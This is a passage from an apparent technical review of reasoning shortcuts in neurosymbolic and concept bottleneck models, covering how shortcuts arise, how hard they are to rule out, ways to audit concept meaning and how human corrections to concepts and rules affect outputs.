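Two pairs of numbers add up to 3, namely 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. A and D can take either pair in either order, which gives four possibilities. B and C then get the other pair, again in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 one-to-one mappings:

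| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If someone tells the model that B is 1, then C must be 2, and A and D must be 0 and 3 in either order. This leaves two mappings, which are the rows of the table with a 1 under B. The paper's introduction gives four, but its later worked examples give two. Four would be right only if different symbols could stand for the same number. A could then be any of the four numbers, with D equal to 3 minus A, but there would also have been 16 mappings at the start, not eight.

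Some shortcuts let two concepts trade places, as pedestrians and red lights can. Takemura and colleagues prove that a model free of shortcuts has no such pair, but that ruling out such pairs does not rule out every shortcut. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each symbol is one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. The symbols could then be read as 0, 1, 2, as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one does not. An expert who asks only which pairs of concepts the model might confuse would miss this.

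### Why training permits shortcuts

Let g be the true concept values in a scene, and let α(g) be the values that the encoder reports for it. If β is the rule that turns concepts into an output, the encoder has learned a shortcut when α changes at least one combination of concepts but

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes α as a relabelling that leaves the output unchanged.

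Whether such relabellings exist depends first on the rule. If two yes-or-no concepts are combined as 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations gives a different number from 0 to 3, so a model with correct outputs must have correct concepts. If they are combined as "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same output, and the encoder can replace any of these with another without changing the output. Most useful rules also give the same output for several combinations, because they reduce many situations to a few actions.

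The number of possible shortcuts grows very quickly with the number of concept combinations that lead to the same output. For M such combinations, a sufficiently flexible encoder can map each one to any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. The driving model also has a concept for green lights, which the ordinary rule does not use. Its three concepts have eight combinations, six meaning "stop" and two meaning "go". That gives 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 relabellings that keep every output correct, and only one is the intended grounding. Most of the others are bizarre, and training may never arrive at them, but a loss on the outputs alone does not penalize them.

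A less flexible encoder permits fewer shortcuts. Suppose a model takes two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and predicts whether the digits differ. Marconato and colleagues count 15 shortcuts for an encoder that processes both images together. If the encoder applies the same network to each image separately, only one shortcut remains, which labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

When the task is to add two digits from 0 to 9, reading each image separately removes all the shortcuts, provided that the training data cover all the sums. Two images of the same digit add up to twice that digit, so their sum determines how the encoder must read it. An encoder that reads both images at once could still swap the left and right digits. Separate reading is harder for a street scene, because someone must first isolate the pedestrian and the traffic light from the rest of the image.

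The third condition is that training includes no concept labels. With labels, training penalises a wrong concept even when the output is right. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, call concept labels the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts, although they are seldom available. A pretrained model could supply them, and Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that matching images with captions teaches these models to separate basic properties such as colour and shape. But they also cite findings that these models sometimes fail to recognise basic visual concepts.

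### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

Shortcuts depend on the rules and the data, so one can look for them before training anything. Takemura and colleagues treat the rules and labelled examples as constraints and ask whether exactly one grounding satisfies them. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete, the same difficulty class as checking entailment from a rulebook. Anyone can quickly verify a second grounding once they have it, but showing that none exists may require an exhaustive search. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

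These results describe the worst case, and solvers handle many practical cases quickly. Bortolotti and colleagues provide a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts for a task. Takemura and colleagues searched eight benchmark tasks for alternative groundings, stopping if they found 10,000, and each search took about half a second or less. They found two for a version of digit addition restricted to the digits 0 to 4, and none when no two digits could share a reading. For a version in which both digits are even or both are odd, they found 35, or one under the same restriction. For two driving tasks with 21 concepts, the search reached the limit of 10,000.

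The driving counts are weak evidence about models trained on a full dataset, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight invented examples for each task that did not involve digits, and adding examples can only lower the counts. Xu (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*. One-to-one mappings make sense for digits, which all take their values from the same list, but a red-light detector and a left-turn-lane detector have no list in common. When Xu forced one benchmark with coloured 3D objects into a common list, 90.91% of the pairs of alternative groundings appeared to have no symmetry connecting them, while every well-defined version of the analysis gave 0%. The order in which a configuration file listed the attributes also affected which values the forced version treated as interchangeable.

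### How many labels are enough

If the rules leave several groundings possible, a person can remove the ambiguity by telling the model what some of the symbols stand for. Takemura and colleagues prove that this takes at least log_r(k + 1) answers, rounded up, where k is the number of shortcuts and r is the number of possible values per symbol. The four-symbol example has seven shortcuts and four values, so the minimum is log₄ 8 = 1.5, or two answers. Two answers are enough if they are about the right symbols. Learning that A is 0 leaves the first two rows of the table, and learning that B is 1 leaves only the first. Asking about D after A would not help, because the rule already determines D.

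In the worst case, one has to ask about every symbol on which the possible groundings disagree. This happened on one of the driving tasks, where the repair procedure had to fix all 21 concepts. On the other task, it reportedly did not succeed within 100 steps. That is hard to understand, since each step fixes a new concept and fixing all 21 leaves only one mapping by definition.

In this analysis, an answer such as "B is 1" settles what B means everywhere, whereas the label "pedestrian" on one photograph settles only how the encoder should read that photograph. Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible encoder can fit all the labelled combinations of concepts and get the others wrong. Excluding every shortcut may therefore require labels for every combination, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. An encoder that has to treat similar objects alike needs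 far fewer labels, because what it learns from one pedestrian carries over to others.

### When the model learns the rules as well

In the cases so far, a person supplied the rule, so only the concepts could be wrong. Many concept-based models learn both the concepts and the rule. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show that learning both creates many more ways for a model to reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, which they call joint reasoning shortcuts.

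Their example is a model that must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs in which both digits are even, pairs in which both are odd, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. Even digits followed by odd ones are missing. Instead of learning to read ten digits and add them, the model can learn one yes-or-no concept per image, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and subtract the second from the first:

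| Pair | Model's calculation | Is the sum odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0 − 0 = 0 | No |
| Odd, odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | No |
| Odd, even | 1 − 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Even, odd (not in the training data) | 0 − 1 = −1 | Yes |

The calculation is right for every pair in training but fails on the pair left out. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than intended, and Bortolotti and colleagues observed in their experiments that learned rules tend to be too simple.

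When no one has named the concepts in advance, a model can still be correct if it uses one unnamed symbol for every 4 and another for every 7, as long as its rules treat the symbols accordingly. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned concept matches exactly one true concept, apart from its name or a reversal such as "not red" for "red", and if the rules undo these changes and then apply the correct logic. A person with some labelled examples can then recover the names. If the model uses the same symbol for 4 and 7, renaming cannot separate them.

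Their counting formula gives many more shortcuts when the model also learns the rule. If the task is to decide whether two bits differ, an encoder that reads both images together has 15 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. When the model also learns the rule, 168 combinations of encoder and rule give the right answer every time. Eight of these have the intended semantics, and the other 160 are joint shortcuts.

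Remedies that work when the rule is fixed often fail when the model also learns the rule. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate, but the model may still learn the wrong rule, which then fails on combinations missing from the training data. A person who reads the rule can spot such an error, such as a subtraction where there should be an addition. If the concepts are unnamed, however, the reader has to work out what each symbol means before judging the rule.

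### What a proof about "pedestrian" covers

A proof about a rulebook shows that a property holds for the concepts as the model reports them, α(g), whatever α is, but the person who wrote the property wanted it to hold for the intended concepts, g.

Suppose the ambulance's only rule for emergencies is "go if there is no pedestrian", and a checker correctly proves that in an emergency it never goes when "pedestrian" is true. If the encoder has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", the proof actually shows that the ambulance never passes a red light in an emergency, which the rule was meant to allow. It doesn't show whether the ambulance stops for people in its path.

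The intended claim can still be true when a model has learned a shortcut. Under the ordinary rule, the car with swapped concepts stops for every pedestrian, because it mistakes pedestrians for red lights and has to stop for those too. But the proof is the same whether or not the concepts are swapped, so only evidence about the encoder can show whether they are. If a second network replaced the written definition of a pedestrian, as Xie and colleagues do for stop signs, someone would still have to check that this network recognizes pedestrians and not something else.

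### How often trained models take shortcuts

A model won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. Xu trained models on the sums and products of digits, ten times per task, and looked for cases where the output was right but the digits were wrong. There were 94 in 40,000 evaluations, or about 0.2%, and all of them occurred where the product was 0. Any number times 0 is 0, so a model that mistakes the 7 in 0 × 7 for a 3 still gives the right answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, all such cases occurred with 7 instead.

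Many of these cases may be ordinary misreadings that happened to leave the rule's result correct. Xu calculated that 6.2 would occur per training run if each model made its usual mistakes on each digit independently, but 9.4 were observed. Only the difference suggests that training itself favoured wrong concepts where they did not affect the result. Twelve other sums and products also allowed more than one reading in principle, but no model used the alternative readings.

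Results are much worse on other tasks. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on digit addition in which the two digits in each training example are both even or both odd. Nine ordered pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10, for example, and a model could read every such pair as 8 and 2 and still get the sum right. A method that learned only from the sums identified 27% of the digits correctly. On small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid, it identified 32%.

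Low digit accuracy is more likely to come from missing information about what the digits look like than from a general failure to learn from images, because Galván-López and colleagues reached 96% and 99% with a related method that was also given one labelled image per digit. Model design also matters. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found significantly fewer shortcuts on digit tasks when each network output corresponded to exactly one logical symbol.

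These figures do not show how common shortcuts are in practice, because researchers often choose or build the benchmarks to admit shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to gauge. The risk should be lower for models trained with labels for every concept, such as the bird and knee classifiers of Koh and colleagues. Models tend to report even badly grounded concepts with high confidence, so a high score does not show that a concept means what its name says.

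### Does it matter if the output is right?

Marconato and colleagues argue that a shortcut does no harm if all that matters is accurate outputs that obey the rules, because it leaves the accuracy unchanged and the model still computes its output from the rules. By that standard, a car that always stops when it should is a good car even if its concepts don't mean what their names say.

This is right as long as the rules and the kinds of situation stay the same. But a model "obeys the rules" here if its output agrees with the concepts it reports. The ambulance that drives at a pedestrian obeys its emergency rule in this sense, because its trace records no pedestrian. Accuracy on the old task does not reveal this problem, and reusing concepts under new rules is one of the main reasons to build such models.

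Confusing two concepts misleads people who inspect a decision, even when the rules stay the same. If the model reports a pedestrian as a red light, an investigator who asks why the car stopped gets a false answer even when stopping was right, and an engineer who corrects "red light" to "false" may be deleting the only sign of the pedestrian. How serious this is depends on the concepts. A car may never need to distinguish two kinds of roadside obstacle, so labels are more useful for pairs such as pedestrians and red lights, where a different rule would require different actions.

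## Checking concept meaning against evidence

A model can swap or merge concepts and still get every output right, so an engineer who wants to know what its "red light" concept responds to has to check the concept against photographs. The most direct way is to label what each photograph contains and measure how often the encoder's output matches the labels.

### Labelling photographs afresh

Suppose an inspector labels 200 street photographs that were not in the training data. Of these, 120 contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian, 40 contain both, 20 contain only a red light and 20 contain only a pedestrian. An encoder that swaps the two concepts is right about "red light" in the 160 photographs that contain both or neither, and wrong in the other 40. Its overall accuracy of 80% makes it look like a mediocre detector of red lights and hides the swap, so the breakdown matters more than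 the total. An inspector who suspects that an encoder confuses two concepts should look for photographs that contain only one of them, even if such scenes are rare on the road.

A confusion matrix, which counts what the encoder reported for each true combination of concepts, provides this breakdown. Marconato and colleagues recommend it whenever labels are available, along with a summary figure called concept collapse:

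collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of possible combinations and p is the number that the encoder outputs. Two concepts have four combinations. An encoder that merges pedestrians into "red light" outputs only "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapped encoder outputs all four combinations, so its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect encoder's. A low collapse therefore rules out merging but not swapping.

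New labels are only as reliable as the annotators and the instructions they follow. CUB's species-wide labels, for example, are sometimes wrong for a particular photograph. Concepts can also be vague. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) point out that words such as "large" or "damaged" can mean different things in different tasks. If two careful annotators disagree about whether a car is damaged, a mismatch between the encoder's output and one annotator's label is weak evidence that the encoder is wrong.

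### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can do the labelling instead of a person. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from three such models with the reference labels of three datasets. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that it finds. Both are averaged over the concepts.

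| Labelling model | Artificial 3D shapes (precision / recall) | Celebrity faces (precision / recall) | Birds (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are for the simplest concepts, the colours and shapes of computer-drawn objects. The paper suggests that these pictures look too different from the photographs used to train the models. The figure of 0.97 for birds is surprisingly high. If the reference labels were the usual species-wide ones, a labeller who looked only at the photograph should have disagreed with many of them.

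All three labelling models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. To measure how much better they do on a particular set of concepts, a person has to label a sample and compare the models' labels against it. If the same vision-language model supplied both the encoder's training labels and the audit labels, the audit measures how well the encoder reproduces that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

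Good outputs do not show that a model's concept labels were good enough. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested a model whose concepts came from CLIP. The task, on a dataset of artificial shapes, was to spot a red pill-shaped object. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 out of 1 on the task and 0.57 on the concepts. A model that always answered "absent" would score just under 0.5. An ordinary concept bottleneck model with a full set of correct labels scored 0.99 on both the task and the concepts.

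A few hundred expert labels can repair much of this. Debole and colleagues had labels for 340 images and extended them to the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives similar images similar labels and is less certain about images unlike the labelled ones. They measured similarity with a pretrained network, and chose which concepts to label next by finding the least certain predictions. On CUB, where 340 photographs are 7% of the training set, the concept score was 0.82 with CLIP's measure of similarity. The best model without expert labels scored 0.79, an ordinary model trained on the same 340 photographs scored 0.70, and one trained on all the labels scored 0.86. The gain was larger on photographs of skin lesions, at 0.67 against 0.42, although the "concepts" there were seven diagnoses, which most people would not consider an explanation.

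The method also improved calibration. An encoder is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the photographs it scores at 0.8 contain the concept. The calibration error of Debole and colleagues' models was between 0.02 and 0.04 on all four datasets, while for the models without expert labels it ranged from 0.14 to 0.89. An engineer who reads a score of 0.2 for "pedestrian" needs calibration as much as accuracy, because without it she cannot tell how likely a pedestrian is.

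### Covering part of the image

Labels show whether a concept prediction is correct, but not which parts of the image it depends on. An encoder could predict "red light" correctly in every test photograph by detecting the brake lights of waiting cars. To check for this, the engineer can identify the pixels that influence the concept's score, or alter some pixels and see whether the score changes.

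A saliency map colours each pixel by its estimated influence on a concept's score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied such maps to bird classifiers and found that the score for "wing" depended on the entire bird, while the score for "leg color" did not depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the maps rarely matched the named part, though there were exceptions, such as a dagger-shaped bill. The maps often highlighted the bird's eye, whatever the concept, and different concepts with similar scores often had similar maps.

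These findings are suggestive, but saliency maps are estimates, and the 2021 paper warns that existing methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) adds that each map explains only one image and one model. It also argues that tests should include datasets with concept labels for each image, since otherwise people may conclude that these models cannot learn to use the relevant parts of an image. This argument is fair, because labels assigned to a whole species force an encoder to predict parts that are not visible in the image.

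Changing the image gives more direct evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call the smallest part of the input that settles a concept its local region. For "red light", this is the patch of pixels that shows the traffic light. They propose three tests of whether an encoder ignores the rest:

- Masking covers the region of one concept and measures how far the scores of concepts elsewhere in the image move. If the engineer covers the pedestrian, "red light" should stay at 0.9. If she covers the traffic light, it should fall.
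- The adversarial test leaves the region alone and searches for the change to the other pixels that moves the score most.
- The third test compares real images that have the same true value for a concept, and records the largest difference in their scores.

Masking would expose the swapped encoder, because covering the pedestrian would lower the "red light" score. But it requires someone to mark where each thing is in the image, and a grey rectangle in the road is unusual enough that it may disturb the encoder. The adversarial test can produce images that no camera would record, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. The third test avoids strange images but may not distinguish between two faults. If one red light scores 0.9 and another, in fog, scores 0.2, the encoder may be failing to recognise the light in fog rather than relying on irrelevant pixels.

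Raman and colleagues conclude that many concept-based models in common use fail such tests, and that this can happen even when the training data contain no misleading correlations. But their tests do not apply to every concept. "Wet road" or "dusk", for example, may depend on the whole scene, which leaves no irrelevant part to cover.

### Exchanging encoders between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose another test, which needs no marked regions. They train several models independently on the same concepts, then swap parts so that one model's task predictor receives concept scores from another model's encoder. Accuracy should change little if "red" means red in both models, but should fall sharply if each encoder has learned to pass information in a form that only its own task predictor can use.

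They tried this on drawings of a single coloured shape, with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position and a task with five possible answers. They trained the models jointly, with λ again the weight on concept errors. All figures are percentages.

| λ | Accuracy with own encoder | Accuracy after exchange | Concepts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
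| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With a small λ, the models still solve the task almost perfectly, but their concepts are useless outside the model, including to a human reader. Exactly four of the ten concepts apply to each drawing, so an encoder that always predicted "absent" would match 60% of the labels.

On CUB, with λ at 1, the exchange lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.2%. Shuffling the true concept values among the concepts before passing them to the task predictors reduced the predictors' accuracy from nearly 100% to about 0.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 200 species. The task predictors therefore used the identity of each concept, not just the number of concepts present. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez infer that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

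This is too generous, because encoders can share a mistake. All the encoders in the study started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels. If they all recognise the species and infer the leg colour from it, they are interchangeable even though none of them uses the legs in the image. The audit of CUB described earlier gives some reason to suspect this.

The proposed remedy also made encoders much more compatible with each other but only slightly better at detecting the named concepts. It trains one encoder with five task predictors at once and randomly withholds a fifth of the concepts from each predictor, to prevent the encoder from learning a code that works with only one of them. At a λ of 0.1, accuracy after an exchange rose from 26.1% to 48.6%. The share of concepts that matched the labels rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%, barely more than always answering "absent"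 would achieve.

### Uncertainty between rival meanings

Independently trained encoders can also help with a single decision. In one of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's examples, five encoders score "grey legs" for a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird. The scores are 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their average is 0.52, which on its own would look like one undecided encoder. To separate disagreement from indecision, one subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual encoders from the uncertainty of their average:

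disagreement = H(average of the scores) − average of H(each score)

where H is entropy, which is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at a score of 0.5. Here the result is 0.47. Five encoders that all scored 0.52 would have a disagreement of 0, and the likely explanation would be a blurred photograph. The model in this example named the wrong species, a shiny cowbird, and the contested leg colour accounted for a large part of its uncertainty. Across the test set, predictions with more disagreement behind them were more often wrong.

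When models learn their concepts from outputs alone, disagreement between separately trained models can reveal a reasoning shortcut without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues explain that if the rules and data allow only one grounding, every model that fits them perfectly must predict the same concepts. If they allow several, separately trained models may learn different ones. BEARS, a method from 2024, makes disagreement more likely by training an ensemble of encoders, usually five to ten, to produce correct outputs through different concepts.

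Suppose half of the ensemble has the right grounding, and the other half swaps pedestrians and red lights. For a photograph of a pedestrian crossing at a green light, half of the models predict a pedestrian, half predict a red light, and all predict a green light. The average predictions are 0.5 for "pedestrian", 0.5 for "red light" and nearly 1 for "green light", and the car stops under either grounding. The engineer now knows not to rely on the names "pedestrian" and "red light", and she can focus her labelling on those two concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way repairs shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary model's uncertainty.

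Ordinary models give no such warning, partly because most score each concept independently. If a single encoder gave 0.5 to both "pedestrian" and "red light", it would also imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is there, and hence a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises that, which pushes the encoder to become confident in one of the two readings, right or wrong. An ensemble avoids the problem because each member can be confident in its own reading. A later method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that starts with every concept unknown and fills them in step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matches or improves on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

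Neither method corrects a concept, so someone still has to give the model examples of, say, pedestrians. Agreement within an ensemble does not prove that a concept is right, because all ten encoders may share a wrong grounding, especially if it is easier to learn than the intended one.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) defines concepts from very few labelled examples. A network turns each image into a point, and the average position of a concept's labelled examples becomes its prototype. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. On a version of digit addition with many shortcuts, one labelled image per digit raised the concept F1 score from 0.04 to 0.96. On real dashcam images, with 126 images labelled for 21 concepts, the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied by about as much as the scores themselves. The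 method works best if images of the same concept lie close together, which is easier to achieve with handwritten digits than with street scenes.

### Concepts defined by pictures

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes are positions in a space that nobody can see. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) instead give every prototype a picture. They exaggerate when they argue that an ordinary concept bottleneck model provides no way to verify what its concepts mean, since the tests above provide some check. But those tests examine one image at a time, whereas a set of pictures could in principle show a concept's whole meaning at once.

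Their model computes an output in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the nose in a portrait, and masks everything else.
2. A neural network compares each part with a fixed number of prototypes and gives each prototype a weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has its own list of concepts. The probability of a concept is the total weight of the prototypes that have it, and a threshold then makes it true or false.
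4. A task predictor computes the output from these hard concepts.

A driving model of this kind might treat one part of the junction image as follows:

| Prototype picture | Weight for this part | Has the concept "red light"? |
|---|---|---|
| A round red lamp on a pole | 0.7 | Yes |
| A red lamp in the shape of an arrow | 0.2 | Yes |
| The brake light of a car | 0.1 | No |

The probability of "red light" is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. (The actual model gives each prototype a probability for every concept instead of a plain yes or no.) Colamonaco and colleagues call the first and last columns the concept alignment table. In this table, "red light" means "looks like the round lamp or looks like the arrow". A person can check the table for mistakes, such as a brake light listed as a red light, which would affect many images.

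Two design choices keep the pictures faithful to the prototypes they represent. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a real training image, so a reader sees a lamp instead of a blur. The model also recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its picture, so these numbers cannot contain information that the picture lacks.

These restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly. The table gives concept and task accuracy as percentages. Concept accuracy is balanced, meaning that present and absent cases count equally.

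| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck (concepts / task) | Prototype model (concepts / task) | Network without concepts (task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2 / 99.6 | 99.2 / 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3 / 84.0 | 78.5 / 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Birds | 89.9 / 63.6 | 90.0 / 63.4 | 64.5 |

A person who finds a wrong prototype can delete it or correct its concepts. To test this, Colamonaco and colleagues corrupted the training labels of the coloured digits, relabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. As a result, some prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Correction recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the bad labels, with no retraining. In an ordinary encoder, the same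 mistakes would be spread over thousands of weights, so nobody could delete them by hand.

### How far the pictures can be checked

The table defines "red light" by what an image part looks like, but a neural network computes that resemblance. A person can therefore approve every row without checking how the model applies the definitions. The network might match a red coat to the round lamp because both are red, and the table would not reveal this. The weights also always add up to 1, so a part that resembles none of the prototypes still gets its concepts from whichever ones it resembles most. People again need labelled photographs to find such errors, although the trace makes each error easier to understand once found because it shows which picture the model chose.

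Masking gives a firmer guarantee because pixels outside a part cannot directly affect the match. But the segmentation network uses the whole image to outline each part, so the outline could in principle carry some information about the rest of the image. The design allows a readable task predictor, but the experiments used a small neural network for that step.

The guarantee does not help on CUB, where Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole image as a single part. They also trained the model on features from a network already trained to recognise species and concepts, not on the photographs themselves. A prototype for "grey legs" is therefore an entire bird, and a person who compares it with a new bird cannot tell whether the legs affected the match. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, the model could do well by matching each bird to a similar species and copying that species' concepts.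 The sample rows in the paper come from the other datasets.

The amount of checking also grows quickly. The digit model has 30 prototypes, which a person can review in a minute or two, and the face model has 120. The bird model's 350 prototypes and 112 concepts make 39,200 entries, many of them about details that only a birdwatcher would notice. In tests on pictures of 3D objects, more prototypes made the model more accurate, and Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between accuracy and the effort of reading the prototypes.

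One of the paper's research questions is whether humans can verify the meaning of concepts by examining these tables. The researchers answer it with example rows and their own judgment that the concepts are clearly recognisable in the pictures. They report no study in which participants looked for misaligned concepts. The corrupted digits would have suited such a study, since the researchers knew which labels they had changed and could have counted how many of the resulting faults people found. The editing results show only how much accuracy improves once someone has identified the wrong prototypes. It is safe to assume that most people could identify them for digits, but not that they could do so for 350 birds.

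## Correcting concepts and rules

A person who finds a wrong concept score can replace it and have the model recompute the output, which researchers call an intervention. They can also intervene by adding or editing a rule in the rulebook, or by marking concepts the model should not use and retraining it. Replacing a concept score affects one decision, whereas changing a rule or retraining the model affects every later decision.

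Experts can also use interventions to test a model. Changing a concept value tests whether the output depends on that concept as the expert expects. Editing a rule tests whether the outputs follow the model's rules, and retraining tests whether the model can do its task without a concept the expert rejected. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to corrected concepts as a practical test of whether it reasons from its concepts as experts would.

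Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. Suppose swelling is a good sign of arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting the model's "swelling" score can then improve the diagnosis, although making the knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

### One correction on the road

For example, the encoder scores an image of a child crossing at dusk at 0.45 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "red light". The rule is "stop if pedestrian or red light". The engineer sees the child in the image and sets "pedestrian" to 1.

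| | Pedestrian | Red light | Output with hard concepts | Probability of "stop" with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 0.05 | Go | 1 − 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.48 |
| After | 1 | 0.05 | Stop | 1 − 0 × 0.95 = 1 |

She can also switch "green light" on or off, which should not change the output because the rule does not mention green lights. If the output does change, the model is not computing it from the displayed rule.

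In CMR, the same correction can fail because the rule selector normally takes the image as input, so the correction does not reach it. If the selector gives "stop if red light" a weight of 0.9 and "stop if pedestrian" a weight of 0.1, correcting "pedestrian" raises the output only from 0 to 0.1, so the car does not stop.

### Accuracy as corrections accumulate

Koh and colleagues simulated an error-free expert by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 grading scale. The task suits corrections unusually well because radiologists use these concepts to decide the grade.

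On the bird photographs, the researchers corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and skipped any part of the bird that was not visible. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. They picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird shown.

Independently trained models gained most from correction, probably because their task predictors had been trained on true concept values, the kind an expert supplies. One jointly trained knee model, whose training put very little weight on concept errors, performed slightly worse when given the true values. Accuracy before correction did not reliably predict these differences. Models with a linear task predictor gained less than those with a small neural network, although both were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain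 this difference.

Debot and colleagues measured the effect of correcting every digit in digit addition. All figures are percentages of correct sums.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a neural task predictor | 97.41 | 100.0 |
| CMR | 97.25 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44 | 94.68 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 94.11 |

The last two models still get more than 5% of sums wrong when they have both digits right, probably because they also use vectors computed from the images, which the corrections do not fix. CMR's perfect score comes from a version whose selector received the predicted concepts instead of the images, so a correction could also affect the choice of rule. Corrections might work less well with a selector that receives images.

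More recent designs are meant to combine a side channel with a good response to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, introduced one called MixCEM and tested it on six image tasks. Its accuracy rose significantly as they corrected more concepts, even on tasks where they had removed most of the concepts from the list. Strict bottlenecks did much worse on those tasks.

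### Adding rules to a rulebook

To test corrections to rules, Debot and colleagues gave CMR a rulebook that was too small. The model could learn at most nine rules for each sum, although ten pairs of digits add up to 9. It merged cases, both for 9 and for other sums. One rule for the sum 3 amounted to "the first digit is 1 or 3, and the second is 2 or 0". This rule is correct for 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, but it also holds for 1 + 0 and 3 + 2, so the selector had to avoid it for those pairs.

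The researchers compared the learned rules with the correct ones, added all but one of the missing rules, and continued training. Once the rulebook contained "1 and 2" for the sum 3, the selector used that rule for 1 + 2, and the merged rule changed to "3 and 0". The learned rules ended up correct in every run.

This happens because one training term rewards rules for resembling the cases they cover. The merged rule leaves four concepts open, and each open concept halves its score, so it scores 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. When the rule only has to cover 3 + 0, it can specify both digits and score 1.

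This is an impressive result, but the researchers had a complete list of correct rules and left only one gap for the model to fill. Nobody has such a list for restaurant reviews. When Debot and colleagues added a decision tree's rules to a restaurant-review model that could also learn its own, accuracy stayed about the same. The selector also may not use a rule that has been added.

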